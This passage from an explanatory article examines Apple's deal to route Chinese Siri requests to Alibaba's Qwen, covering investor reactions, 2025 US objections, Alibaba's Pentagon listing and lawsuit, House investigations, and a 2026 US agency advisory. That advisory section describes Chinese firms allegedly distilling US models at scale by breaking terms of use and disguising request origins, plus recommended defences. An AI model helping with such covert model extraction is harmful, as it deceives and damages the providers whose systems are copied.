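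Kramer thought that without the Alibaba deal, iPhones would be harder to sell, but people would still buy them because they could download AI apps themselves. The later figures fit this view better than the claim that Apple's Chinese business depended on the deal.

### What does Alibaba gain?

Alibaba's clearest benefit is reaching more users, since people could start using Qwen through Siri without first looking for its app. They apparently have to sign in, so Alibaba could also gain account holders whom it can later serve directly. Nobody knows yet how many people will use Qwen this way, since only developers have been able to test the connection.

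Investors have treated the partnership as good for Alibaba. Its US-listed shares rose about 4% in premarket trading after news of Apple's registration in July 2026, according to The Standard. The partnership had been public for 17 months by then, so investors were probably reacting to the lower risk that it would fail.

When that risk seemed to grow after the New York Times article in May 2025, Alibaba's Hong Kong shares fell by as much as 4.8%, according to *Alibaba shares slide as AI deal with Apple faces U.S. scrutiny* (Yang, 2025). The wider market also fell that day, and Alibaba had recently published disappointing revenue, so the article may not explain the whole fall.

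A share price reflects investors' expectations, so it can't establish what Alibaba will earn. Neither company has published payment terms. Apple may pay Alibaba for each request, Alibaba may pay for its place in Siri, or no money may change hands. Every request uses computing power that somebody has to pay for. If Apple doesn't pay, Alibaba would have to recover the cost another way, for instance from people who continue into the Qwen app and buy something.

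Catherine Lim, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, expected the deal to bring Alibaba cloud revenue. She didn't give an amount in the published part of her note. Alibaba may also have charged for helping train Apple's China-specific model, but nobody has reported the terms.

### What did US officials object to in 2025?

In May 2025, the New York Times reported that officials from the White House and the House Select Committee on China had raised the Alibaba deal with Apple executives, citing three unnamed people. The officials had asked about the terms, what data Apple would share with Alibaba, and whether Apple would make legal commitments to Chinese regulators. Two of the people said Apple's executives couldn't answer most of the questions when they met the committee in March.

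The officials worried mainly that Apple would help Alibaba improve its AI. Alibaba could learn from the requests of Apple's customers, and China's military might then benefit from the better models. Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, called Alibaba "a poster child" for military-civil fusion, China's strategy of using civilian companies and research to strengthen its armed forces. He also said it was "extremely disturbing" that Apple had not been open about the agreement.

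Alibaba's October 2026 no-training promise addresses part of this objection, if Alibaba keeps it. But the promise doesn't cover what Alibaba's engineers might learn by working with Apple. The reports about the China-specific model describe Alibaba helping Apple, though Alibaba could also have gained know-how from Apple.

Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a US think tank, argued more broadly that the United States was in an AI race with China and that American companies should not help Chinese companies "run faster". A promise about training data doesn't address this objection, because Alibaba could also benefit from money and new users.

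Lim's note gives Allen's argument some support. She wrote that Alibaba might delay spending on research and infrastructure until the future of the Apple deal became clearer. If she was right, the deal could speed up Alibaba's AI work even without data from iPhones. But no one can estimate the effect while the payment terms are secret.

Officials also worried that Apple would bring censored chatbots to more people. People in China can already download Qwen, so putting it in Siri mainly makes it easier to access. The objection applies more strongly to the filter that Apple's own AI features will reportedly include.

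They also worried that Apple would become more exposed to Chinese laws on censorship and data. This has largely happened, because Apple has registered its own AI service in China and so must follow the country's content rules.

### Later accusations against Alibaba

US pressure on Alibaba has grown since then, but the later measures were not responses to the Apple deal. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported on a White House memo that accused Alibaba of giving technology support to the Chinese military against targets in the United States. The memo did not specify the targets, according to Bloomberg's *White House Memo Claims Alibaba Has China Military Ties, FT Says* (2025).

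On 8 June 2026 the US Defense Department added Alibaba to its list of Chinese military companies. The list has 188 entries, including state-owned arms businesses and private technology companies (Tang, 2026, *Alibaba sues the US Defense Department*). At the same time, the department added Baidu, whose image search Apple uses in the Chinese test version.

In September 2026 three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused Alibaba and five other Chinese companies of copying the abilities of US models through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. In their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the agencies accept that distillation can be legitimate, but say the Chinese companies used it on a huge scale, broke US companies' terms of use and disguised where their requests came from.

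According to the agencies, Alibaba used distillation to improve Qwen. In late 2025 it allegedly drew on several of Anthropic's Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-5 to make its own models better at writing software, conversing with customers and creating images. The advisory's passages about Alibaba do not mention Apple. Its three immediate recommendations are that US AI companies detect suspicious use, alter their answers to suspected copiers and share information.

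If the agencies are right, Chinese iPhone users may get answers from a model that Alibaba improved by copying OpenAI, Apple's partner elsewhere. The 2025 worry about data then seems less serious, because copying answers from leading US models would probably improve Qwen much more than ordinary Siri requests about holidays and house inspections would.

### What did the House committees investigate?

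Two US House committees published a report on Chinese AI models on 20 November 2026. One was the Select Committee on China, which had questioned Apple about Alibaba the year before. Their investigation began in April, when the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026) named Alibaba among the Chinese developers whose models the investigation would cover.

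According to the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), the committees were mainly interested in American companies' consumer products that use Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They requested documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The report's foreword does not name Apple alongside these companies. One link to Alibaba was Airbnb's use of an Alibaba model for customer service, MeriTalk reported.

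The House Committee on Homeland Security and its partner committee were worried about Chinese models spreading through the American economy, where companies can adapt and rename them until customers no longer know their origin. Apple's Qwen connection is for the Chinese market, Alibaba runs the service, and Siri asks users before it sends anything to Qwen. But the committees also warned in the foreword that a company using an AI model brings in the priorities of the model's developers, and that concern could still apply to Apple.

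### How do Apple's and Alibaba's defenders answer?

Alibaba rejects the military accusations. On 23 June 2026 it sued the Defense Department to get off the list, arguing that its inclusion had "no basis in fact or law" and that the process was unfair. A spokesperson said Alibaba was neither a Chinese military company nor part of any military-civil fusion strategy, according to Global Times' *Alibaba sues US defense department over 1260H tag* (2026). This contradicts Krishnamoorthi's description. The denial came before the September advisory, so it does not address the accusations about copying.

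Apple, Alibaba and the White House did not comment for the New York Times article. One possible defence of Apple is that Qwen is only for its Chinese customers. If an American buys and uses an iPhone in the United States with a US account, Siri will not send requests to Alibaba. This is a good answer to fears about Americans' data, but those were not the main objection in 2025, and Alibaba could benefit from the deal even if every user were in China.

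Some US politicians have also rejected this kind of defence in a dispute over memory chips. In July 2026 a group of senators led by the Republican Jim Banks and the Democrat Chuck Schumer asked Apple not to buy chips from CXMT and YMTC, two Chinese companies on the Defense Department's list. They objected even to using the chips in devices meant only for China, according to Prokerala's *US lawmakers ask Apple to drop plans to source chips*. The request did not concern Qwen, but politicians who take this view of chips could easily take the same view of AI.

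Apple's defenders can also argue that without a Chinese partner, the company would have no competitive AI product in China. Vey-Sern Ling, a managing director at the private bank Union Bancaire Privée, said in 2025 that Apple would eventually need a Chinese AI partner to keep its phones competitive and had "much more to lose than Alibaba" if it walked away.

This argument is strongest for the chatbot connection, since ChatGPT could not fill that role in China. It is weaker for features such as photo editing, which Apple might have been able to offer without putting Qwen in Siri. However, Alibaba reportedly helped train Apple's model for China. Ling's prediction looks less urgent now that iPhone sales have grown for several quarters without AI.

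### Does any US rule restrict the deal?

No US rule appears to stop Apple from offering Qwen to its customers in China. A July 2026 news report on Slashdot noted that US companies were not prohibited from using Chinese AI models, and Apple then released its test versions and announced a December launch.

The Defense Department's list has a narrower effect. Since 30 June 2026, the department has been barred from signing new contracts with listed companies or subsidiaries they control, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Alibaba sues Pentagon over blacklist decision*. The list also limits listed companies' ability to hire lobbying firms in the United States. Being listed can damage Alibaba's reputation, and the company says it is losing American backers, but the list does not ban private companies such as Apple from working with Alibaba.

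In 2025 the Trump administration discussed putting Alibaba and other Chinese AI companies on a list that would prohibit them from doing business with US companies, according to the New York Times. Such a ban could end the Apple deal.

The US government can also influence Apple without a formal ban. In 2022 it pressured the company into abandoning an earlier plan to buy chips from YMTC. Dropping Qwen after the December launch would be harder, because Apple would have to take a feature away from people already using it.
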